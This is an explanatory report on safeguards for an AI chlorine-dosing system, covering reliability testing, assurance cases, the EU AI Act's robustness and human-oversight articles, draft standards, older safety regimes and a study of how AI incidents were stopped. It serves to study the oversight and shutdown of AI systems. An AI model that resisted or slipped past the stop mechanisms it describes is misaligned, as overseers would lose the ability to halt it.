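Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p on each demand. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long run of passes is unlikely, so the tester can look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in n tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the true probability of failure is below about 3/n. Supporting the 0.01 figure for the dose limit therefore takes 300 tests, and supporting the 0.1 figure for the operator takes 30 drills. If the operator fails one drill, the works needs 46 drills in total to support the 0.1 figure.

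The tests have to be independent. Xu's full system recovered in all 300 of one set of trials, but those trials reused 18 cases. Independent trials would support a failure rate below 1%, but if every repetition of a case gives the same result, the evidence amounts to 18 tests and the upper bound is about 15%. The correct bound is probably somewhere in between, since different faults can affect the same case differently. Xu warns against treating the trials as hundreds of independent cases.

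Valves raise the same problem. A technician can open and close the trip valve 300 times in an afternoon, but this doesn't show whether it will move after months of standing still, because a valve that moved a minute ago will almost certainly move again. The works needs 300 first movements after a normal idle period, which would take 300 years with one valve tested yearly. Thirty waterworks with similar valves could supply them in ten years, if their water and maintenance are similar enough.

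Likewise, the 30 drills support the 0.1 only if they cover different operators at unpredictable times.

### Why drills age faster

Engineers can run 300 software tests of the dose limit overnight and repeat them after each update, but 30 operator drills take two and a half years at one a month. If a fifth of the operators leave each year, about 43% of those employed at the start will have left by the end. The works may also have changed its alarm screen by then, in which case the early drills tested a different procedure.

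Frequent drills keep skills fresh, but they can also affect the result. An operator who has had a false alarm every month may assume a real alarm is another drill and wait for someone to call it off. The works can reduce this problem by requiring operators to press stop at every alarm and never criticising anyone for doing so.

Equipment can also change between tests without anyone deciding to change it. Carlucci and colleagues found that everyday variation in how people work can gradually erode the calibration and independence of safeguards. At the waterworks, a technician might connect the dose limit to the trip valve's analyser while its own is being repaired, and nobody might switch it back. Each safeguard would still pass its own test, but the risk would rise from about 0.00009 to 0.005 a year.

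### Why nobody can test the total

The tolerable frequency of an overdose is once in 10,000 years. By the 3/n rule, the works would need to run for 30,000 years without an overdose to support that figure directly. A group of 100 identical waterworks would still need 300 years, and their models and staff would change in that time.

Simulation does not solve the problem. Engineers can simulate 30,000 dangerous commands, but at one drill a month an operator would need 2,500 years to respond to them. Testing without the operator would omit a safeguard that the calculation depends on. The simulation would also include only the shared failures its designers had thought of. For AI agents that carry out long chains of actions, even a reasonably complete test of the agent itself may not be feasible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes reliable coverage as economically infeasible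 for most deployers.

The works can still test the safeguards together. With the pump disconnected, engineers can freeze the outlet analyser at a normal reading, send a dangerous dose command and see which safeguards respond. In the original arrangement, none would respond. This test would have exposed a fault that 300 separate tests of each safeguard would miss if they all used a working analyser. Combined tests are a good way to look for shared causes of failure, although they cannot prove a figure like 0.0001.

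### Stating the case

Because nobody can measure the total, the owner has to argue for it from measurements of the parts. The main claim of the assurance case might be that "when the model commands a dangerous dose, overdosed water reaches houses less than once in 10,000 years." The claims that together support it are listed below it, each with its evidence and assumptions.

Carlucci and colleagues mark each safety requirement in their study as evidenced, violated or unknown. The same labels work here. Suppose the waterworks has installed the second analyser, still tests both once a year, and has completed its tests of the other safeguards:

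| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model commands a dangerous dose at most once a year | One year's log with one such command | The model and the water stay the same | Unknown |
| The dose limit fails at most once in 100 demands | 300 varied fault injections without a failure | The injected faults resemble real ones | Evidenced |
| The trip valve fails at most once in 100 demands | 300 proof tests at similar waterworks without a failure | The valves, water and maintenance are comparable | Evidenced |
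| The operator fails at most once in ten demands | 30 unannounced drills without a failure, staffing records | Thirty minutes are available and someone is always at the desk | Evidenced |
| Each analyser has silently failed at most 0.5% of the time | Yearly proof tests and repair records | The tests reveal every dangerous fault | Unknown |
| The analysers do not fail together | Separate power supplies and sample pipes | Different technicians and test solutions | Unknown |

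The main claim is also unknown, because it depends on all six rows. A long report on the 300 fault injections would not change that, so the owner can use the table to decide what to do next. Replaying several years of records would give a better estimate of how often the model commands a dangerous dose. Monthly tests with water from the main, using separate test solutions, would help test both analyser claims.

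The reviewer should also check the argument that connects the rows. Here that argument is the calculation with two analysers, and the reviewer should be able to repeat it and see how the result changes without credit for the operator. Chambers warns that concentrating on numbers can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent the human errors they have identified. He also criticises desk analyses done without knowledge of how operators work, so the reviewer should visit the control room and ask an operator to explain the procedure.

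Each assumption needs a named person who watches for changes and knows which claims to withdraw. If the works moves the night operator to another building, the drill results on file no longer support the fourth row. The works then has to suspend the main claim, and perhaps run the old controller with its slow, fixed rules, until new drills are complete.

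## What the EU AI Act requires of each kind

If the waterworks is in the European Union, its dosing system may also have to meet the EU AI Act. The Act has no separate classes for automatic safeguards and operator procedures. It puts backups and "fail-safe plans" under robustness in Article 15 and stop buttons under human oversight in Article 14. The supplier has to work out which safeguards count towards which article. "Fail-safe plans" are the hardest to classify because the phrase could mean a mechanism or a procedure.

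### Whether the dosing system is high-risk

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including use as a safety component in the water supply. The 2024 definition of "safety component" included any component whose failure endangers people, so it would clearly have covered a chlorine doser.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk, according to Recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an introductory paragraph that explains the law but is not binding. An AI system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, but not if it serves solely for convenience, automation, efficiency or better performance.

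How a provider describes its product therefore matters more than before. A company could argue, weakly, that its dosing system is not a safety component because it is sold to save chlorine and the waterworks' own trip valve handles safety. Towns add chlorine to kill germs, and the system decides how much to add. A better argument relies on Recital 55 of the original Act, which describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect it but are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. Dosing is arguably part of how a waterworks functions, so the system may not fit that description.

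The European Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Until the Commission settles the matter, a careful provider would treat the dosing system as high-risk and record its reasons.

### What Article 15 makes compulsory

Paragraph 4 of the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Technical and organisational measures "shall be taken" to achieve this. The paragraph permits but does not require technical redundancy. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

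A provider does not breach Article 15 merely by lacking a spare computer. A provider that has one may still be in breach, because the article also covers the model's own errors.

AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, illustrates redundancy with a system that screens reports made to the police. Its non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025) describes running copies of the system in several data centres, so that the service continues if one centre fails. If one copy misjudged a report, the others would too. The guide deals with such errors separately, through monitoring and corrections by police officers.

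The duty to take measures covers both kinds of safeguard. A written shutdown procedure can count as an organisational measure even if it is not a form of redundancy. But the duty is to take "technical and organisational measures", which suggests that organisational measures are not enough on their own. The sentence that sets out this duty does not specify who must take the measures. AESIA assigns most of them to the provider and some to the deployer, who must know the backup and fail-safe plans and follow the maintenance instructions.

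The article leaves open how much resilience is enough. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which sounds less demanding than "as resilient as possible". In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticise the article for setting no metrics or thresholds, and recommend stating what must stay stable and under which disturbances. For the waterworks, a provider could state that the dose stays within 20% of the correct value when the flow meter freezes for ten minutes.

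This approach makes a claim testable, but it leaves out some safeguards. Tamponi and colleagues define robustness as stable performance, and a trip that stops the dosing reduces performance to zero. The Act counts fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness, so a provider also needs to test whether the system stops safely when it can no longer perform.

### Mechanism or procedure?

The Act does not define "fail-safe plans", but *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) uses the term for "mechanisms enabling the system to safely interrupt its operation". These mechanisms should act when certain anomalies occur or when the system operates outside limits set in advance. In ordinary English, by contrast, a plan is something people write down and carry out, such as an evacuation plan. The recital's description fits the waterworks' hardware watchdog well but fits the stop button poorly, because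 the button relies on the operator to interrupt the system.

The recital supports a mechanism reading, under which only automatic safeguards count as fail-safe plans. The wording of both texts supports it too, because the article lists the plans among "technical redundancy solutions" and the recital lists them among technical solutions. Article 14 also covers the stop button separately.

Reading "plans" as procedures would include manual stops. Supporters of this reading can point out that lawmakers chose the word "plans" for the binding text, and that a recital can help interpret an article but not override it. The recital also introduces its mechanisms with "for instance", so they are only an example. Article 15 mentions backup plans in the same phrase, and restoring a backup often takes an engineer.

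A compromise is to treat a fail-safe plan as a documented arrangement with technical and human parts. AESIA's guide fits this reading best. It says the system should be ready to interrupt its own operation, but it also lists human intervention at any time as an example of a protocol for safe failure. Providers should also supply tools that help staff carry out an action plan after a failure.

The readings have different consequences for a provider that relies on a manual stop alone.

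| Reading | Is the manual stop a fail-safe plan? | What the provider still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | No | Other technical measures that make the system as resilient as possible |
| Procedure | Yes, if people can carry it out reliably | Why further technical measures were not possible |
| Compromise | Only together with equipment that detects the fault and reaches a safe state | That the human and technical parts work together in time |

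The mechanism reading has better support in the text but is not certain. No court can have tested it on a high-risk system, because these duties do not apply yet. The provider has more to prove under all three readings, so the choice between them matters less.

### Why a stop button alone is unlikely to be enough

Article 9(5) makes a manual stop hard to defend as the only safeguard. It tells providers to manage risks in a set order:

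1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to mitigate and control the risks that remain.
3. Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

A dose limit belongs to the first or second step. The button is a control measure, and the operator's instructions and training on when to press it belong to the third step. A provider without a dose limit would have to explain why a simple check in a separate controller was not technically feasible, which would probably be difficult.

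The remaining risk must also be acceptable, but the Act gives no figure for this. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, does not set a level either. It requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk.

Suppose the provider adopts the waterworks owner's limit of one overdose in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. With one dangerous command a year, an analyser that has silently failed 0.5% of the time and an operator who fails once in ten demands, the stop button alone gives

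0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10

That is one overdose every ten years, about 1,000 times the limit, so the provider would fail its own criterion regardless of how a court interpreted "fail-safe plans".

AESIA recommends a remedy that combines both kinds of safeguard. The system first alerts the person responsible, and if nobody responds within a safe time, it shuts itself down. The dosing system could sound an alarm and stop the pumps after 20 minutes without a response, since the holding tank allows 30. If this timed stop fails once in 100 demands, independently of the operator, the result is

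0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.006

This is about 17 times better than the button alone, and the timed stop counts as a fail-safe plan even under the mechanism reading. It still misses the limit by a factor of 60, because the operator and the timer rely on the same analyser. The provider also has to decide what counts as a response to the alarm. If silencing the alarm cancels the timer, an operator who silences it and misjudges the situation disables both safeguards. Only pressing stop or a confirmed fall in the chlorine level should cancel the timer.

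The provider cannot simply rely on the waterworks' trip valve instead, because Article 15 concerns the AI system, and the valve is an external automatic safeguard that the provider neither supplied nor tested. But the provider can state in the instructions that the system may be used only with a working trip that has its own analyser.

### Human oversight and the split in Article 14(3)

Article 14 requires the provider to let a person intervene, even if the automatic safeguards are perfect. Under Article 14(4)(e), which Perez quotes, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". This applies as far as it is appropriate and proportionate, so the means of stopping can vary with the system.

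Article 14(4)(e) is a rule about people because it gives the people assigned to oversight the power to intervene, which an automatic trip does not do. The word "procedure" does not settle whether a person must act, any more than "plan" does. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines a procedure as a "specified way to carry out an activity or a process", which would also fit a sequence that a machine runs by itself.

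Article 14(3) divides oversight measures according to who puts them in place. The provider can build them into the system before sale, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. At the waterworks, the provider built in the stop button, while the works has to staff the desk and run the drills. The provider has to identify the deployer's measures before sale, so it cannot wait until after an accident to say that the works should have had two operators.

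"Built in" has a broader meaning in Article 14(3) than in the safeguard inventory, because it includes measures that need a human decision. The stop button is therefore a built-in oversight measure under the Article, but it is still an operator procedure. An assessor who copied the "built-in" label from the provider's legal documents into a risk calculation could credit the button with 0.01 instead of 0.1.

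Perez argues that the stop requirement does not resolve the hard questions, including who may stop a system, when, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Article 26 resolves part of this by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who must call a manager before pressing stop arguably lacks that authority. Neither article sets a response time or a minimum number of staff.

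### Who has to act, and when

The provider has to do most of the work before it sells the system. It must identify the risks, choose measures in the order set by Article 9(5) and test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. It must then describe the oversight measures in the technical documentation and include signed and dated test reports. For the waterworks, these reports would cover the 300 fault injections on the dose limit.

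The provider also needs information about parts it did not make. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment systems built on other companies' general-purpose models. The company that assembles the final system is responsible for its compliance, but it may struggle to get the technical details from the model's developer. A provider that wants to count a second model as a backup would have the same difficulty, because it needs to know whether the two models share an origin.

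The system then undergoes a conformity assessment under Article 43, the formal check that it meets the requirements. For AI in the water supply, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body, so the first independent person to read the evidence may be an inspector who asks for the documentation later, perhaps after an accident. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

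Article 13 requires the instructions for use to cover the system's level of robustness, the circumstances that could affect it, the oversight measures and any necessary maintenance. For the waterworks, useful instructions would specify how often to test the watchdog, how many minutes the operator has and which faults the standby controller does not cover. AESIA also recommends stating the lowest acceptable robustness values. If the provider cannot guarantee them, it should offer a way to alert a person, interrupt the system, or both.

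Once the system is running, the deployer has to use it according to these instructions, assign the overseers and monitor its operation. The Omnibus softened Article 4's general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 separately requires trained overseers, so the change is not a reason for the waterworks to stop training its operators.

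If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Suspension differs from pressing stop, which halts the pumps within minutes, because it may last for weeks. The storage tank holds only ten hours' supply, so the works can comply and keep supplying the town only if it has another way to dose the water. Article 26 does not explicitly require such a fallback, but a deployer without one would have to either break the law or leave people without water.

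Deployers should also be careful about improving safeguards themselves. According to the CEN-CENELEC draft, a deployer can count as a provider in certain circumstances, such as when it substantially modifies the system. Before the works rewires the provider's watchdog to start the old controller automatically, it should ask the provider whether this counts as a substantial modification. Otherwise it may take on the provider's duties without noticing.

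### The draft standards

Providers would normally rely on European standards for the details of how to comply. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that a provider following a standard can claim a presumption of conformity once the standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. The provider then does not have to defend its own method line by line. An annex maps each part of the standard to the law it covers, and the presumption is weak if that mapping is vague.

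The Commission asked for robustness and human oversight as separate items, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. The drafters have since split the main standard, prEN 18229, into more parts than they first planned.

| Part of prEN 18229 | Earlier subject | Current subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging | Draft available |
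| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | Draft edition dated January 2027 |
| 3 | None | Human oversight | Draft published in August 2026 |
| 4 | None | Accuracy | Project began in August 2026 |
| 5 | None | Robustness | Project began in August 2026 |

Older references can therefore mislead. AESIA's guide still names Part 2 as the future basis for assessing robustness. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2025), lists a version of Part 2 that covers accuracy and robustness, with a comment period that closed on January 6, 2026. The German institute DIN still uses the accuracy and robustness title for Part 2, but the description below it is about transparency. DIN's entry for Part 5 shows that the new robustness project began on August 4.

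The oversight draft is much further along. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives October 7, 2026 as the end of its public comment period. Its table of contents has headings on the time available to react, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as with an agent that sends five texts a second. Another heading, on limits to the remaining risk when deployers implement oversight measures, suggests that the drafters may restrict how much risk a provider can leave to its customer's staff. These are only headings, and the drafters can still change the text after the comments.

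The two standards will probably call for different evidence. In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, expected the oversight standard to set criteria for testing whether oversight works, with people taking part where necessary. It expected the robustness standard to set rules on choosing measures and on the technical conditions for measuring them. In practice, providers would run timed drills for the stop button and inject faults to test the watchdog. The Centre did not expect the robustness standard to list every technique or prescribe one measurement for all systems, so providers should not count on it to set a fixed failure rate.

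The division could also leave the meaning of "fail-safe plans" unclear. If the robustness standard covers only mechanisms and the oversight standard covers only people, an alarm followed by a timed shutdown would fall under both. A provider could satisfy each standard separately without testing the whole sequence. Testing the alarm, the operator's response and the shutdown together avoids this problem, whatever the final standards require.

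### Application dates and machinery

The EU postponed the duties partly because standards were late. The Omnibus, which made this change, entered into force on July 27, 2026. The National Law Review reports that the rules for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure, will now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law will apply from August 2, 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also places the new deadlines in 2027 and 2028.

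The robustness project began only 16 months before the first of these dates. The drafters can build on the earlier text, but they still have to agree on a draft, invite comments and vote. The Act's duties do not depend on a finished standard, so a provider should prepare to show compliance with its own evidence.

Besides changing the timetable for machinery, the Omnibus moves the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I (recital 42, quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). AI in Section A products has to meet the Act directly, while most of the Act does not apply directly to Section B products. The law for each Section B product will in time adopt requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15.

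A later legal act will add these requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers may rely on relevant standards under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety rules. The meaning of "fail-safe plans" could therefore come up again in machinery law. How the provider sells the dosing system also affects which rules apply. Separate software for running a waterworks may fall under Annex III, while AI built into a pump as a safety component may fall mainly under the Machinery Regulation.

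### The provisions applied to the waterworks

Assuming the dosing system is high-risk and the provider sells it separately from the pumps, the six safeguards relate to the Act as follows.

| Safeguard | Main provisions | Responsible party | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | Articles 9(5) and 15(4) | Provider | Fault injections, signed test reports |
| Hardware watchdog | Article 15(4), as a fail-safe plan on any reading | Provider, with tests by the works | Deliberately hung computer, timed stop |
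| Trip valve | Articles 13 and 26, if the instructions require it | Works | Proof tests, records of its separate analyser |
| Standby controller | Articles 14(3) and 26, if the provider identified it as an oversight measure | Works | Timed changeovers by different operators |
| Alarm and stop button | Article 14(3) and (4)(e), Article 26 | Provider for the button, works for the alarm and operator | Unannounced drills, staffing and training records |
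| Rollback to the previous model | Article 15(4), as a backup plan | Provider for the software, works for the decision | Timed rehearsal, including the decision |

Of the measures in this table, the trip valve has the weakest legal backing. If the provider leaves it out of the instructions, none of these articles clearly obliges the works to keep it, test it or give it a separate analyser. The works should therefore ask for these requirements in writing before it buys the system.

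## Why regulators treat the two kinds differently

The EU AI Act ranks design first and training last, much as older product safety law does. Regulators of machines, medical devices, trading and cars have each decided how far to rely on a person to stop a system, and their arrangements differ. Their reasons help a provider predict how an inspector may view a stop button.

### Rules in four older fields

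EU machinery law treats an emergency stop as a back-up to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. A manufacturer therefore can't sell a press with an exposed blade and rely on the emergency stop button. It must first fit a guard, probably with an interlock that stops the blade when someone opens the guard. The rule comes from the 2006 Machinery Directive, which *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces from January 2027.

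A regulator can check at the factory whether an emergency stop button meets the technical requirements, which concern hardware, but not whether anyone will press it. A document from the European Commission describes an emergency stop as a control plus everything needed to stop the hazardous functions quickly "without creating any further risks". The button must be red on a yellow background, easy to see and quick to reach. Some mobile and construction machines also have a cover or similar protection against accidental presses.

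Medical device law ranks safety measures by how little they leave to the user. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires manufacturers to start with safe design and manufacture, then add protection against the risks they cannot eliminate, and only then provide information. The maker of a painkiller pump, for example, would first limit the flow mechanically, then add an alarm, and finally print a warning in the manual. *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the compliance website CECheck, gives the same three steps for machinery.

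The regulation lists alarms in the second step, among protection measures, although an alarm protects the patient only if a nurse responds. Its steps therefore do not quite rank automatic safeguards above human ones.

Trading firms in the EU need both kinds. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, a firm must have automatic limits that block an order if, for example, its price or size is out of line. It must also have a kill function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, and its compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to it. The limits and the kill function cover different failures. For example, when Knight Capital's router made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, a limit on order size might have let nearly all of them through.

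Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves, a system that reaches its limits first signals the driver to take over. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car begins to bring itself to a safe stop. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also cover vehicles with no driver, which must reach a safe condition by themselves.

| Field | Automatic part | Human part | How the rules combine them |
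|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Guards and interlocks | Emergency stop | The person backs up the machine |
| Medical devices | Safe design, automatic protection | Responding to alarms, following instructions | The maker does as much as possible before relying on the user |
| Algorithmic trading | Limits on each order | Kill function | The firm needs both, in no set order |
| Lane-keeping cars | Automatic stop | Takeover by the driver | The machine backs up the person |

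Machinery and lane-keeping cars use the person in opposite ways, but in both cases something else protects people if one person fails to respond.

### Reasons for ranking built-in safeguards higher

A regulator can examine a built-in safeguard before anyone buys it. If the supplier sells the dosing system to 200 waterworks, one series of 300 fault injections tests the design of the dose limit for all of them. Running 30 operator drills at each works would take 6,000 drills, and nobody can run them until the works have hired their operators. But testing in advance covers only what is the same at every works. If one works installs its analyser where the water barely mixes, the dose limit there will fail in a way that no factory test could reveal.

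Built-in safeguards also work when the control room is empty. But they still depend on staff to test and repair them, and a plant that cuts its operators may well cut its technicians too. A stop button becomes useless as soon as nobody is there to press it, whereas a neglected built-in switch gets worse over years, which gives an inspector time to notice.

Regulators also treat the two differently because a built-in safeguard has one responsible maker, while no single order could correct the habits of 200 control-room crews. When Cruise had to correct its collision software, one recall covered all 950 cars.

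This reason is weaker for AI agents. Bengio and colleagues find that responsibility for managing their risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, and that none of them can make an agent reliable alone. The EU AI Act can also pass the duty to act to the company less able to stop a system. Perez points out that a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act, even if the company that trained the model still runs it.

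The main reason for the ranking is probably that the assessor may never see the deployer. Product regulators check what a manufacturer sells, so they can read an instruction such as "keep the desk staffed" but cannot watch anyone follow it. Regulators who supervise operators can give procedures more weight. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor operators to be licensed and tests them on simulators. According to Perez, a sudden stop in the process industry can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so a safe shutdown requires trained operators to carry out the steps in order.

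If this explanation is right, the ranking partly reflects what a product regulator can see, and a well-drilled crew may still deserve credit. A waterworks could reasonably ask for more credit than its supplier could, because it can produce records of drills with its own operators.

### Reasons against a fixed ranking

If the designer of a built-in safeguard overlooks something, every copy has the same fault. Suppose a region-wide flood makes the model choose dangerous doses at all 200 waterworks. There is a 1% chance that the dose limit has a design fault that this flood exposes, in which case it fails everywhere. Each operator has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others.

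| Safeguard | Average number of towns that receive an overdose | Chance that all 200 do |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit alone | 2 | 1% |
| Operators alone | 20 | Practically zero |
| Both | 0.2 | Practically zero |

The dose limit is ten times better on average, but it could fail in every town on the same day. With operators, such a failure would affect about 20 towns instead of 200. A regulator responsible for the whole region therefore has a reason to require operators, but the owner of a single waterworks does not share that reason. The operators would be less independent in practice, because the same supplier may have designed their screens and their training.

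Ranking automatic stops first also assumes that stopping is safe, but sometimes it can do harm that somebody has to weigh. During a major fire, the waterworks might do better to send out slightly overdosed water than to let the hydrants run dry. Engineers can build some of this into a trip, for example by giving it a higher limit while the fire brigade is drawing water, but they cannot anticipate every such conflict. A person needs time to weigh the harms, so this is a good argument for human judgement only when the decision can take hours rather than seconds.

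Lawmakers have begun to address this concern in proposals. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required AI developers to be able to shut down their largest models. According to Perez, it would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and only one other proposal he examined would do the same.

People may also have a claim to human control that doesn't depend on error rates. Suppose the waterworks used AI to decide whose water to cut off for unpaid bills. Even if the AI made fewer mistakes than a clerk, a customer who missed a payment while in hospital could reasonably expect a person to listen to her. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whose work Perez discusses, list several purposes a person may serve in an automated process, including correcting errors, giving reasons and respecting the dignity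 of those affected.

Some laws recognise a limited version of this claim. From January 2027, Colorado will let consumers request human review of an adverse automated decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Perez notes that a person contesting a loan decision or a grade wants someone to reconsider it, not to halt the model.

Nobody drinking the water has an interest in a slower chlorine valve, so the claim to human control is no reason to make the valve wait for an operator. But the claim does show that a ranking based on how often harm occurs should apply only to safeguards meant to prevent that harm.

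### Can oversight shift the blame?

Requiring a human overseer may protect the company more than the public. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. According to Perez's summary of the study, these policies make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform. Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang call the person in this position a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for a system without controlling it. Crootof and colleagues add that designers have an incentive to keep a person in the process even when that person has no effective way to act.

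After the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although it had switched off the automatic braking and left one person to watch the road. Prosecutors did charge the operator, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Defenders of oversight can reply that operators should be given enough time, information and authority rather than removed. An honest time budget would help, because it can show that a response was impossible before anyone is blamed for not making it. In the reactor example, the budget that rules out credit for the stop button also clears the operator of blame. This reply works only if someone independent checks the budget, since a company that wants a scapegoat will not write down that the task was impossible.

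Defenders can also correctly say that blame and safety are separate questions in principle, because a law could require both an operator and a trip and still make the provider pay whenever the trip fails. But in practice, a provider that expects to blame the operator has less reason to pay for a good trip. A regulator who requires oversight should therefore also settle in advance who is liable.

Removing people from the process would not end the dispute over blame either. After an overdose at a fully automatic waterworks, the provider could blame the technician who calibrated the analyser. Crootof and colleagues suggest that lawmakers should first specify what the person is there to do, and then regulate the person and the machine together.

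Perez goes further and argues that human oversight is the wrong starting point for a law on stopping, because it requires a person where the person is the part most likely to fail. He writes that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then calls someone. His argument is persuasive where operators have seconds to react, but in his own study of incidents, organisations, and so people, carried out most of the recorded stops.

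### Seven binding requirements among forty

Much less law on stopping exists for AI as such than for machines or trading. Perez surveyed 40 instruments that govern AI, including laws, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement on stopping. He counted an instrument if it does at least one of the following:

- It gives a public authority the power to order a halt.
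- It obliges a company to carry out a halt.
- It requires the system to have the capacity to halt.

The seven are the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mainly affect a service or its use. In California, for instance, a provider must withdraw a customer's licence if the customer alters the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The provider must do this within 96 hours of learning of the change, and the system keeps running for everyone else.

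Thirteen of the 40 instruments are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting them as one reduces the total to 28 and raises the share with a binding requirement from under a fifth to a quarter.

A more important limit is that Perez left out laws, such as vehicle codes, on activities that existed before AI. He mentions a Texas vehicle law that requires the state to suspend, cancel or restrict a company's authorisation if its automated vehicle is unsafe to operate. The survey also excludes the machinery and trading rules, although they apply to AI that controls a press or places orders. It therefore shows that lawmakers writing about AI have rarely dealt with stopping it, not that six out of seven AI systems have no legal duty to be stoppable.

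In the survey, only the EU act and its code for general-purpose models treat the ability to stop as part of a system's design. Elsewhere, the law relies on someone deciding to suspend, withdraw or recall the system. Most lawmakers who have addressed stopping AI have therefore started with human decisions, whereas machinery law starts with physical guards.

### What stopped AI systems in practice

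In his incident study, Perez found no stop in about 80% of cases. The cases came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He used 80 incidents to develop his method and had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. He then removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them. The stops in the other 241 break down as follows.

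| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff in the system | 32 |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

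The database rarely includes stops that prevent harm, whether a trip valve or an operator made them, so the low number of technical cutoffs does not mean that automatic safeguards seldom work.

The study also assessed whether a stop had been possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. This pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems, meaning those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The table splits the 632 cases in two ways.

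| Group | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that are not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, is an example of missing authority. American courts used it for years despite evidence that it was inaccurate and racially skewed. Switching it off would have been easy, but nobody had a clear duty to suspend it. By contrast, a security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall lacked the technology to recognise the hazard in time.

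### How far to trust the incident study

The study is unusually open about its method. Perez fixed the questions before the classification began. He registered the rules for settling disagreements after looking at the disagreements in 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the whole set. The two AI classifiers agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was possible in only 60%. Perez then rechecked 24 cases on which both had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed five. Two AI systems can therefore agree on a wrong answer, as the redundant models at the waterworks did.

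Some of the study's classifications are hard to reconcile. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study doesn't count this as a stop because it excludes withdrawals made after the harm is complete. Yet it counts Uber's suspension of its test programme after the Tempe death. Perhaps the difference is that Uber's other cars still posed a danger, but so did the mall's other robots.

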